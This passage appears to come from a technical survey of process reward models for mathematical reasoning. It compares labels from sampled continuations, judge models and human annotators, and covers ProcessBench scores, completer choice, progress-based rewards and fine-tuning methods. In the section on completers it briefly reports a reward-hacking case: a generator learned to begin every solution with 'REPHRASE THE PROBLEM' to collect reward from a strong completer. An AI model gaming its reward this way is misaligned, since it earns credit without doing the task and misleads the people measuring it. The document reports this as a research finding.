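| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% |

Uesato and colleagues suspected that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics. That holds for grade-school problems but not for olympiad problems. Some of the errors in the olympiad solutions may be missing justifications rather than false statements, since the graders also counted these as errors if they affected the solution's validity. Either way, each flawed solution that reaches the right answer shows that its flawed steps can be completed successfully, and a model similar to the one that wrote it should find other successful completions.

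The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If a model finds the first error in a share *a* of the faulty solutions and accepts a share *b* of the sound ones, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

expressed as a percentage. A model that accepts every solution has a = 0 and scores 0, however many sound solutions it accepts.

### Labels from continuations, a judge and people

Zhang's team, part of Alibaba's Qwen group, first built reward models in the usual way. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each, and drew eight continuations from every step. The resulting models did no better than majority voting at choosing solutions, and were much worse at finding errors than a model trained on PRM800K, the smaller set of human labels.

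To find out whether the labels were at fault, the team trained reward models, each on labels from a different source. One source was a *judge*, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution and assessed every step directly. The table shows best-of-8 accuracy averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 | F1, all of ProcessBench | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH |
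|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd*'s data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Continuations (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because the continuation labels and the judge's labels cover the same 860,000 solutions. Continuation labels did better than the judge's by 13 points on GSM8K but worse by 16 on Omni-MATH. The human labels come from different solutions, so the size of their lead is harder to interpret, but they produced the best results on the two olympiad sets even though they cover only MATH problems.

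Both kinds of mismatch appear in the Omni-MATH results. The reward model trained on the team's continuations found the first error in only 12% of faulty solutions and rejected 46% of sound ones. The model trained on the judge's labels found the first error in 22% of faulty solutions and rejected 5% of sound ones. The first model's false alarms probably occurred because all eight continuations can fail on a hard problem even after a valid step, and the step is then labeled incorrect. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data was too lenient, accepting 95% of sound solutions but finding the first error in only 4% of faulty ones.

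### Why best-of-N can hide the fault

These differences barely show in the best-of-8 column of the table. The four models are within 1.6 points of each other, and the continuation labels that did poorly on ProcessBench scored highest. All four models scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2%.

Best-of-N checks only the final answer of the chosen solution. Out of eight solutions to a hard problem, two might reach the right answer through an invalid step while the other six reach wrong answers. A model that judged validity perfectly would give all eight a low score and choose more or less at random, so it would pick a right answer about one time in four. A model that scored only how plausible the final answer was, without regard to the reasoning, could pick a right answer every time. As the share of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning grows, best-of-N increasingly favours the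 second model.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could find the errors in ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Of the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, a model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data found the error in 1.2%, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%. Yet the two models had nearly the same best-of-8 accuracy, at 64.3% and 64.9%. Two larger models, with 72 billion parameters each, also had similar best-of-8 accuracy but very different F1 scores on ProcessBench. An outcome reward model reached 68.9% on best-of-8 and an F1 of 38.9, while the team's final process reward model reached 69.3% and 78.3.

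In four openly available process reward models, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so ranking solutions by their lowest score often means ranking them by their answers. Zhang's team takes this as a sign that the models had drifted towards judging outcomes. Models that accurately forecast the completer's success should also show this pattern, because the completer has almost no chance of finishing correctly after a wrong answer has been written.

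How to combine step scores into one score for a solution therefore depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is valid. Success rates don't multiply this way, because each one already accounts for the steps that follow. Suppose the success rates along one solution are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and along another 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The first solution is certain to be right, but the second has the higher product (0.44 against 0.24) and the higher minimum. Only the last score ranks the first solution higher. Zhang's team found the same pattern in practice. The last score worked best for models trained on continuation labels, although *Math-Shepherd* had used the minimum. For models trained on human or judge labels, the product and the minimum worked best.

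### Keeping the labels that a judge confirms

The simplest fix is to have a judge check the labels. Zhang's team kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge's labels gave the same step as the first error, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, though best-of-8 accuracy barely changed.

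Trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way, the final 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat majority voting on best-of-8 by 1.4 points. It found the error in 56% of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of filtering mostly transfers a large model's ability to find errors to a small one. The smaller experiment partly supports them, since the judge's labels alone did as well as the filtered ones. But the judge scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly, 12 points below the small model, so requiring agreement probably removed some of the judge's mistakes.

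Continuations are harder to justify if most of the benefit comes from a judge model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench with only a prompt. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a verifier that writes out reasoning about each step before judging it. Using 1% of the labels in PRM800K, it outperformed both prompted judges and conventional process reward models on ProcessBench. A few human labels may therefore be more useful than many continuations.

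Zhang's team labeled a step correct only if more than a set number of its 8 continuations succeeded. They tried thresholds from 1 to 7, and performance fell as the threshold rose. This seems to conflict with *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which argues that steps with very few successes affect training like wrong steps mislabeled as correct, because the rare successes come from accidents such as a later self-correction. Both findings can hold, because 1 success in 8 may come from a wrong step in an easy problem or a valid step in a hard one, and a higher threshold labels both as wrong.

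### Correcting the labels without a stronger judge

Dividing a step's score by the completer's success rate on the bare problem separates the two cases better, as Sun and colleagues had already shown with this ratio. SCAN builds on the same ratio. Ding's team first ran four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on ProcessBench and compared the first step from which no continuation succeeded with the first error experts had marked. The continuations placed the error too early mostly on problems that the completer seldom solved. On problems it usually solved, the labels were more reliable, and the typical mistake was to place the error slightly too late, because the completer could still recover for a step or two after it.

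SCAN therefore labels only problems that the completer usually solves, and it softens the labels just before the apparent error. If c is the share of successes after a step and s the share from the bare problem, then

label = min(c / s, 1) for the two steps before the first step with no successes

and earlier steps keep their hard labels. In the cinema problem, s is 0.5 and the first step with no successes is step 4. The label of step 2 is 0.875 / 0.5, capped at 1. The label of step 3, the faulty one, falls from 1 to 0.25. (A problem that the completer solves only half the time might not pass SCAN's filter, but the arithmetic is the same.)

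A 7-billion-parameter SCAN reward model, trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the PRM800K model's 56.5. Adding samples from two more completers raised SCAN's score to 59.1. The paper's headline improvement, from 19.9 to 59.1, exaggerates the benefit of cleaner labels, because 19.9 is the score of an untrained model prompted to act as a judge. Although their overall scores are similar, the better SCAN model rejected sound solutions more often than the PRM800K model. On Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems, it accepted only 53% of the sound solutions, compared with 86% for the PRM800K model.

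SCAN also doesn't address invalid steps like the cancelled sixes. It doesn't sample continuations for solutions with right answers, and for easier problems it assumes every step in those solutions is correct.

Xie's team instead uses a small language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly revised the step being scored to reach the answer. If so, the continuation counts as a failure. In the cinema problem, the only successful continuation after step 3 corrected that step, so the count falls from 1 to 0 and the hard label becomes "bad". The team tested the method on human-labelled steps from PRM800K with seven completers. Ordinary hard labels matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps, and the filtered ones on 67% to 69%. *Math-Shepherd* reported 86% agreement on grade-school problems, and the difference in problems probably accounts for much of the gap.

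The filter can only turn successes into failures, so it can't correct the label of a valid step from which the completer fails. To correct such labels, Xie's team trains a reward model on the filtered labels and uses it to relabel the same data. Wherever the model's prediction differs from a label by more than 0.3, the prediction replaces the label. The team then retrains the model and repeats the procedure with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. This assumes that when a confident prediction differs from a label, the label is usually wrong, which is reasonable only if most labels are right to begin with.

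| Training labels | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| With self-corrected continuations removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| With relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The accuracies printed beside the 44.3 imply a figure closer to 47. The score for the claim that 481 is prime fell from 88.9 to 42.6 after filtering and to 35.8 after relabelling. The best-of-8 results are less impressive, because majority voting over the same eight solutions reached 75.8%.

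### Keeping two scores

A reward model can estimate both whether the steps so far are correct and how likely they are to lead to the right answer, instead of deriving one estimate from the other. *DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses PRM800K to train the first score and *Math-Shepherd*'s data to train the second, then multiplies them to get the final score. The researchers first trained a separate model for each score, then used both models to label a common set of solutions and trained a single model with two outputs on those labels.

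On ProcessBench, the success score alone had an F1 of 25.3, and the correctness score alone had 57.5. Multiplying the two gave 63.0, and the model with two outputs reached 65.5. The next table gives the accuracy of the solutions these methods selected from 64 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems.

| Generator | Majority voting | Correctness score | Success score | Product | Product, joint model |
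|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 55.6% | 59.4% | 54.4% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 84.0% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 82.4% | 82.4% |

The chain rule of probability, which Wu and colleagues cite, doesn't quite justify multiplying the two scores, because it would need the probability of success given that the steps are correct. The scores are also correlated, at 0.81 across Mistral's solutions, although the paper calls them orthogonal. Among solutions with wrong answers, however, the correlation is only 0.39, so each score can catch bad solutions that the other misses.

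### Is a forecast enough?

The argument for leaving the success rate unchanged is that it suits how people use the scores. A search procedure should extend the unfinished solution most likely to end in the right answer, and validity is a poor guide to that. For example, when adding 99 fractions of the form 1/(k(k+1)), putting them all over the denominator 100! is as valid as splitting each one into 1/k − 1/(k+1), but only the second is worth pursuing. The success rate also suits training that rewards right answers, because it equals the generator's expected reward from a given prefix, provided that the completer behaves like the generator. On this view, the mismatch between success rate and validity does harm only when someone reads the score as a judgment of validity.

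The selection results partly support this. In Zhang's comparison, models trained on continuation labels chose solutions at least as well as models trained on human labels, though they were far worse at finding errors. In the *DuaShepherd* table, the success score matched or beat the correctness score at choosing solutions with two of the three generators, though its F1 on ProcessBench was less than half the correctness score's.

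Other results count against it. The reward model that Xie's team trained on ordinary hard labels chose the right answer 71.5% of the time, while the generator got 72.7% right in a single attempt, taking the most probable token each time. Labels that identified valid steps more accurately also led to better choices of answers. For all three generators, multiplying the success score by a correctness score worked better than using the success score alone.

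But these gains don't show that the success rate is the wrong target. A perfect forecast made after the last step would be 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, and no second score could improve on it. The correctness score helps because it adds information that imperfect trained forecasts lack. The experiments also don't test the argument where it is strongest, which is on unfinished solutions, because best-of-N compares finished ones. Xie and colleagues say that they lacked the computing power to try their scores in training.

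The argument does not support using the scores to find errors. More than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers contained an error, and even a perfect forecast could score every step of such a solution highly. Similarly, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a reward model trained on pseudo-labels and concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for this test. A teacher checking a proof, or a developer checking whether a model reasons soundly, needs a score that measures whether the steps are valid.

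### After the first error

Once a solution has gone wrong, it is hard to define what makes a later step correct. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. The later steps may follow every rule of algebra and still be false, because they use the wrong value. Whether they count as correct depends on whether each line only has to follow from the one before or has to be true of the problem. In the cosine example, the step after the error states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°. This is true and correctly applied, but it leads to 28 when the answer is 152.

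Researchers have settled on different conventions. Uesato's and Sun's teams counted every step after the first error as incorrect. Zhang's team removed those steps from the training data, to avoid confusing the model. Gadetsky's team, which trains a reward model without step labels or reference answers, builds the choice into the mathematics. If r_t is the model's probability that step t is correct, the probability that the first error is at step j is

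P(first error at j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_(j−1) × (1 − r_j)

so the steps after j play no part. With r = 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for the first three steps, the probability that the third is the first error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.65, whatever comes next.

The success rate is defined for every step, since a completer can continue from any prefix. But after an error that the completer can't repair, every later step scores about 0, so the scores no longer distinguish good steps from bad ones.

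### Mistakes that the rationale corrects

Reasoning models often notice a mistake and fix it, and then the conventions disagree badly. Suppose the cinema solution had taken a different turn after step 3, with invented counts as before:

| Prefix ends with | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Label by first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: with 10 refunds, 120 + 10 = 130 tickets | 1 | 0.125 | incorrect |
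| Step 4: no, refunds reduce sales, so 120 − 10 = 110 | 8 | 1 | incorrect, or none |
| Step 5: 110 × 9 = 990 dollars | 8 | 1 | incorrect, or none |

If every step after the first error counts as incorrect, the correction gets a bad label too, and a reward model trained on many such examples would learn to penalise models for fixing their mistakes. Dropping the later steps avoids this, but then the reward model is never trained on a correction. Hard labels from continuations, by contrast, miss the error in step 3, because every prefix has at least one successful continuation and so every step is labelled correct. The filter that Xie's team uses would come closest to sensible labels. It would label step 3 bad, because the only successful continuation from it revised that step, and steps 4 and 5 good.

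ProcessBench offers little evidence about solutions in which a model corrects its own mistakes. Its solutions average between five and nine steps and come from models that mostly went from problem to answer in a single pass. Wu's team suspects that self-correction is one reason DeepSeek and others gave up on process reward models, since a wrong step is a weaker predictor of the final answer when the model may later correct it.

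The choice of how to combine the scores also matters more here. The corrected cinema solution gets 1 if solutions are ranked by their last step score, but only 0.125 if they are ranked by their lowest. With 0.125, it would lose to almost any rival, including one that looks plausible throughout but reaches a wrong answer.

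## How does the choice of completer change the score?

Whether a solution recovers from a wrong step depends on which model continues it, so two completers can give the same step very different scores. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) defines the "recoverability" of a prefix only relative to a particular model.

### Two steps, three completers

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, whose solution is x = 1 and y = 7. A good first step is to double the first equation and subtract the second, which gives x = 1. A bad first step is to wrongly infer that 10x + 9y = 25. The success rates below are invented, but they follow the pattern the paper describes.

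| Completer | From the problem alone | After the good step | After the bad step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The weak completer can't finish the problem even with x already found. The strong one detects that 10x + 9y = 25 doesn't follow, discards it and solves the equations another way. Only the middling completer's scores show which step was better. Telling 0.99 from 0.97 with any confidence takes several hundred continuations from each prefix, so eight are far too few.

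*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with those factors and ends up with squares of fractions. A strong one finds that the factors don't give whole numbers, switches to 19 × 7 and reaches the correct answer, 205.

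*Athena* compared hard labels with PRM800K's human labels on 50 problems, using eight continuations per step. Labels from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model matched the human labels 78.2% of the time, and labels from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model matched them 83.4% of the time. *Math-Shepherd*'s comparisons had also favoured larger completers. When the Mistral and Qwen models gave the same label, it matched the human label 94.1% of the time, so *Athena* trained its reward model only on steps where a weak and a strong completer agreed.

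The three percentages can also be used to estimate how many steps this filter discards. When two completers disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is right. If all three figures come from the same steps, the completers must have agreed on about 70% of them, and the filter discards the other 30%. The discarded steps are the hardest to label, and the strong completer was right on only about 59% of them.

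### Measuring progress with a separate completer

Setlur's team wanted scores that help a generator reach right answers, whether or not the scores identify valid steps. They argue that such scores should measure progress instead of the success rate, using a "prover", their term for a completer other than the generator.

The case for scoring progress comes from *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, extends each one in several ways, and keeps only the extensions with the highest scores. In the paper's example, the search holds two prefixes with success rates of 0.60 and 0.30, and can keep two extensions. Three possible next steps from the first prefix lead to success rates of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. Three from the second lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. Ranking by success rate keeps the 0.70 and the 0.55, both from the first prefix, although the step to 0.55 lowered the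 success rate. It drops every extension of the second prefix, including one that raised the success rate by 0.20.

The paper combines the two quantities in what it calls the effective reward:

score = success rate under the generator + α × progress under the completer

The researchers tune the weight α. With α = 0.5, and with the generator's own progress used in place of the completer's, the leading candidates score 0.75, 0.525 and 0.60. The search now keeps the best step from each prefix. This isn't an obvious improvement, since a 0.55 chance of success is better than a 0.50 chance. The benefit has to come from variety, because two extensions of the same prefix share any errors in it.

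A *process advantage verifier* is a reward model trained to predict progress, known in reinforcement learning as the advantage. To train one, Setlur and colleagues drew about 20 continuations from each of more than 300,000 prefixes.

Using the generator as its own completer adds very little in training. Reinforcement learning on final answers already makes a step more likely when it leads to success more often than the alternatives from the same prefix. This difference in success rate is the generator's progress. Adding α times this progress multiplies the expected update by 1 + α, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. If the generator almost always fails, its progress is close to zero at every step, so the added term has almost no effect.

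A very strong completer also gives progress close to zero. If the generator just restates the question, a strong completer succeeds equally often before and after that step, so the step scores zero. That score is right for a useless step, but the same completer gives good and bad steps nearly the same score. Rewarding the strong completer's success rate instead of progress is even worse. When the team tried it, the generator learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", because a strong completer succeeds from there.

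### What makes a completer useful

The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on how much one small training update improves the generator's success rate. Write A_gen for a step's progress under the generator and A_comp for its progress under the completer. In simplified notation, the bound is

improvement ≥ c × η × ( Var[A_comp] + E[A_comp × A_gen] )

where η is the learning rate and c is a positive constant. The variance Var and the mean E are taken over the steps that the generator might write next, and then averaged over prefixes. The first term is large when the completer separates those steps clearly. The second is positive when the completer and the generator tend to agree about which steps are better, and negative when they disagree. The theorem assumes that both success rates are known exactly. The paper concludes that a good completer separates the generator's steps without disagreeing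 with it too much, and calls such a completer *complementary*.

The bound looks too generous, because the printed proof appears to reverse a sign partway through. Imagine a perverse completer that succeeds 10% of the time after the good step in the equations problem and 80% of the time after the bad one. It separates the steps as well as the middling completer, so the first term is just as large. But rewarding its progress would teach the generator to write the bad step. For a small update with α = 1, a direct calculation gives the contribution from each prefix as

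improvement ≈ η × ( E[A_gen²] + E[A_gen × A_comp] )

The first term is what the reward for final answers achieves on its own, and the second is what the completer adds. Suppose the generator writes each of the two steps half the time, and succeeds 10% of the time after the good step and 2% after the bad one. Its own progress is then +0.04 for the good step and −0.04 for the bad one, and the first term is 0.0016. The middling completer adds 0.014, which makes learning nearly ten times as fast. The weak and strong completers each add only 0.0004. The perverse one subtracts 0.014, which makes the generator worse. The paper's practical advice therefore needs a slight qualification, because clear separation between steps speeds up learning only when broadly the same steps raise the success rates of both the completer and the generator.

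One way to get that agreement is to build the completer from the generator. A *best-of-K completer* lets the generator try K times and counts a success if any attempt is right. If the generator's success rate is q, the completer's is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ, the same formula as for the chance of a good hard label. This always rises with q, so the completer ranks steps from the same prefix exactly as the generator does, but the gaps between their scores change size. The table shows the gap between a good and a bad step for two hypothetical generators.

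| Attempts (K) | Weak generator (0.10 and 0.02) | Strong generator (0.90 and 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.54 | under 0.001 |
| 128 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |

Extra attempts help the weak generator until the completer starts to succeed from the bad step too, but they only hurt the strong generator. Setlur and colleagues state the initial benefit as a general result. As long as success rates are no larger than about 1/K, the variance term grows with K², while any disagreement grows at most in proportion to K.

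A strong generator may need a weaker completer. If the generator finishes its own solutions correctly 98% of the time after a good step and 94% after a bad one, the scores hardly separate the two. A weaker model that succeeds 60% and 20% of the time gives a gap ten times as wide. In most forms of imitation learning, a student can't do much better than the teacher it copies. A completer's ability doesn't set the same limit, because it only scores steps that the generator wrote and supplies no text to copy.

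The team first tested these ideas on a toy task, in which a small network had to produce a ten-token sequence containing a hidden pattern and earned a reward only if the whole pattern appeared. A single number set the completer's strength, and the network started at a strength of 5. Training with a completer of strength 10 reached perfect accuracy in under 1,000 iterations, while training with the final reward alone took more than 10,000. Only completers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. The researchers calculated every success rate exactly, so estimation error can't explain why the others failed.

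### Results in search

For the main experiments, Setlur's team fine-tuned Google's 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models on MATH and used them as generators. Each completer was a best-of-4 version of the generator. Beam search with the effective reward was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. It matched best-of-N with 1.5 to 5 times less computation according to the abstract, but 5 to 10 times less according to a section of the paper.

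That comparison changes both the search procedure and the score. A narrower comparison keeps beam search and removes only the progress term, so the score is just the generator's success rate. The team reports that adding the progress term made the search eight times as efficient, which is better evidence that the completer matters.

In the experiments with the 2-billion-parameter generator, a best-of-4 completer beat best-of-2, 8, 16 and 32 completers at every beam size. In tests with completers from all three models, the 2-billion generator did best with the 9-billion completer, and the 9-billion generator did best with the 27-billion completer. The 27-billion generator did better with the 9-billion completer than with one of its own size, as expected from the argument about weaker completers.

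### Results in reinforcement learning

The team trained the two smaller generators with and without the progress term. The comparison runs used only outcome rewards.

| Generator | Final accuracy with progress rewards | Lead over outcome rewards | Fewer iterations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | about 26% | about 7 points | 6 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 56% | about 6 points | 5 times |

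Three runs of each generator finished within 0.3 points of one another, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the lead. With beam search, the trained 2-billion-parameter generator also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Scoring every step requires more computation per iteration, but the team estimates that the whole run took less than half the computation needed to reach the same accuracy with outcome rewards. That estimate includes training the generator but not producing the millions of continuations used to train the verifier.

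The 2-billion-parameter model was the better completer for both generators, although larger completers had done better in the search experiments. Both completers fell behind the generators within a few updates, but the fixed verifiers trained on them kept helping. No simple rule about size fits all these results. Setlur and colleagues say it is unclear how to design a good completer for a generator that keeps changing, and suggest training the two together.

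Lee and colleagues tested the same kind of score as a training label. They added progress under a 1.5-billion-parameter completer to the ordinary soft label from an 8-billion-parameter model. Reward models trained on the combined labels reached an average F1 of 36.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 for soft labels alone. On MATH500, they chose the right answer from eight attempts 47.2% of the time, against 45.4%. But the AUC did not improve (0.757 against 0.759), and the combined labels required generating 2.4 times as many tokens.

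### Completers that repair mistakes

Reasoning models go back over their work, so they are likely to behave like the strong completer in the equations example. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), this adds to the noise in labels from continuations. If a completer succeeds 98% of the time before a wrong step and 90% of the time after it, eight continuations will almost certainly give the step a good hard label. The soft label should fall by 0.08, but its standard error is about 0.11. Labels from such a completer also take a lot of compute. Labelling nearly a million steps with eight continuations each took the researchers about 23,000 hours on A100 GPUs, or about 83 seconds per step.

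Setlur and colleagues reduced the reward for each step the completer needed to reach the answer, so that a success after a long repair would count for less. Even with this discount, progress measured with the 9-billion-parameter completer trained the 2-billion-parameter generator less well than undiscounted progress measured with the 2-billion-parameter completer. The stronger completer tended to ignore the generator's prefix and start its own solution. It needed about as many steps after a good prefix as after a bad one, so the discount did little to distinguish them.

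Training can also change how well a model recovers from early mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses problems that a model solves nearly every time, which give ordinary reinforcement learning almost no signal. It starts the model partway through one of its own failed attempts and trains it to continue from there, which aims to improve recovery. A completer improved by this training will give higher scores to the same wrong prefixes. To measure recovery, the paper cuts failed attempts at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of their length, and draws 32 continuations from each cut. The same test could show whether a completer still separates good prefixes from bad ones before anyone generates a full set of labels.

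One version of the method chooses how much of the failed attempt to keep so that the model succeeds about half the time. This suggests that when no middling completer is available, harder problems or longer wrong prefixes can keep a strong one from saturating, so that its successes and failures remain informative.

### Rises and falls against fixed thresholds

A hard label counts a step as good if its success rate is above zero. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *StepWiser* that this treats a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 70.2% of their hard labels were positive. A reward model could do well on such data by classifying nearly every step as correct, so they had to balance the two classes before training. They also tried labels based on the change in success rate, including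 one that calculates progress under a best-of-K completer directly from the generator's own continuations.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, use a ratio that they call Relative Progress Estimation:

P = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

A step is labeled good if its ratio P is at least 0.8. In the cinema problem, the first two steps have ratios of 1.5 and 1.17. The faulty third step has a ratio of 0.125 / 0.875, or 0.14, so it is labeled bad, although its hard label was good. If the next step corrects the mistake and the success rate returns to 1, that step has a ratio of 8. Relative scoring can therefore label both the mistake and the correction accurately.

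Zhao's team compared several labelling rules by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each and testing it on ProcessBench.

| Quantity | Step is good if | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after the step | above 0 | 73.2 |
| Difference | at least −0.1 | 74.1 |
| Difference | at least −0.3 | 74.1 |
| Difference | at least −0.5 | 74.3 |
| Ratio | at least 0.1 | 73.5 |
| Ratio | at least 0.5 | 73.5 |
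| Ratio | at least 0.8 | 75.2 |
| Ratio | at least 1.0 | 72.3 |

The best ratio threshold beats the absolute rule by two points, while the strictest, 1.0, scores almost one point below it. Sampling noise probably explains the poor result at 1.0, because the ratio depends on two estimated success rates. If a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 0.5, and each estimate uses 64 continuations, the ratio comes out below 1 about 46% of the time but below 0.8 only about 11% of the time. Zhao and colleagues drew between 32 and 128 continuations per step, with the most on the hardest problems. With only eight continuations per step, even a threshold of 0.8 would mislabel many harmless steps.

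The ablation is weak evidence for relative scoring in general. *GenPRM* compares the thresholds on the same benchmark it uses for its main result, so the choice of 0.8 may be partly fitted to that benchmark. Its pipeline also discards about half of the solutions because a judge model disagrees with their labels. That filter may explain why even a very loose rule did well. With a difference threshold of −0.5, a step counts as good even if it lowers the success rate from 0.4 to zero, and this rule still scored 74.3.

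Comparing each step only with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. If the success rate goes from 0.90 to 0.74, 0.61, 0.50 and 0.41, every ratio is above 0.8 and every step passes, although the chance of success has fallen by more than half. Sun's and Ding's teams instead divide each step's success rate by the rate from the bare problem. That ratio would fall to 0.46 by the last step, so Sun's threshold of 0.5 would flag the step.

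A relative score, which divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, adjusts for hard problems and poor starting positions, but it doesn't make up for a completer whose continuations show no difference between good and bad steps. In the equations example, the middling completer gives ratios of 1.6 for the good step and 0.2 for the bad one, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. The strong completer gives 1.01 and 0.99, so both steps pass. The weak completer will usually have no successes before or after either step, so the ratio is undefined.

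*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* proposes comparing a step with other steps that the generator might have written from the same prefix. A reward model that only tells easy problems from hard ones would look accurate across a whole dataset but couldn't help choose between these steps. If the generator is also the completer, its average success rate after the next step equals its success rate before it, so a step that beats the average alternative also raises the success rate. This no longer holds with a stronger completer. It would usually choose better steps than the generator does, so a typical step by the generator lowers the completer's success rate, and even the best alternative may lower it. Ranking the alternatives against one another avoids this problem but requires sampling continuations from each of them.

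## How are the scores used to fine-tune a reasoning model?

The simplest method uses step scores only to choose which rationales the generator is trained to imitate. More complex methods work on individual steps by weighting them in comparisons of good and bad solutions, giving a reward after each one, or sampling new continuations during training. The baseline for all of these methods is training on final answers alone.

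### Imitating the best-scored rationales

In this method the generator writes several rationales for each problem and a process reward model picks the one it scores highest. Ordinary training then makes the generator more likely to write that rationale. If y* is the chosen rationale for problem x, and π(y* given x) is the probability that the generator assigns to it, the quantity to minimize is

loss = −log π(y* given x)

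This is best-of-N moved from test time into training. Hanning Zhang, Pengcheng Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, did it with 16 rationales per problem. They compared reward models trained on soft labels, on hard labels and on a label that lies between the two. If a share p of the continuations from a prefix succeed, the in-between label is

label = (1/η) × log(1 − p + p × e^η)

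A very small η gives the soft label and a very large η gives the hard label. One success in 8 attempts gives a label of 0.29 at η = 2 and 0.79 at η = 10, the two values the team used for its main experiments. The formula follows from a training objective that rewards right answers but penalizes the generator for moving away from its original behaviour.

| Labels behind the reward model | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
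|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.9% | 28.6% | 82.0% | 42.8% |
| Soft | 78.5% | 30.4% | 82.9% | 42.8% |
| Hard | 79.0% | 31.5% | 82.4% | 43.8% |
| In-between | 79.7% | 32.5% | 83.4% | 44.7% |

The experiment has no run that selects rationales by their final answers alone, so it can't show what the step scores contributed. *Math-Shepherd* provides a rough substitute. It trained a Mistral 7B model with the same starting accuracies on the model's own solutions that reached the right answer, sampling eight per problem. This brought the model to 79.0% on GSM8K and 29.9% on MATH. Selecting by hard-label scores did no better on GSM8K and 1.6 points better on MATH. The two studies used different training problems, and Hanning Zhang's team added 12,500 new ones because its generators had already seen the GSM8K and MATH training sets and learned little more from them.

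Imitation makes limited use of the scores because the generator learns to copy the entire chosen rationale, including its weak steps, and learns nothing from the other 15.

### Training on preferences between solutions

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) also learns from rejected solutions. It takes a preferred solution y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ to the same problem and minimizes

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

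where π₀ is the generator before training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred solution gains probability relative to the rejected one. When the preferred solution is simply one with the right answer, DPO is a form of answer-only training and has the usual fault of penalizing correct steps along with wrong ones.

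An earlier variant, Step-DPO, compares only the first wrong step with a correct alternative from the same prefix, and it relies on people or GPT-4 to find that step. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, keep all the steps but weight their contributions to each update by their scores. If rᵢ is the score of step i, its weight is

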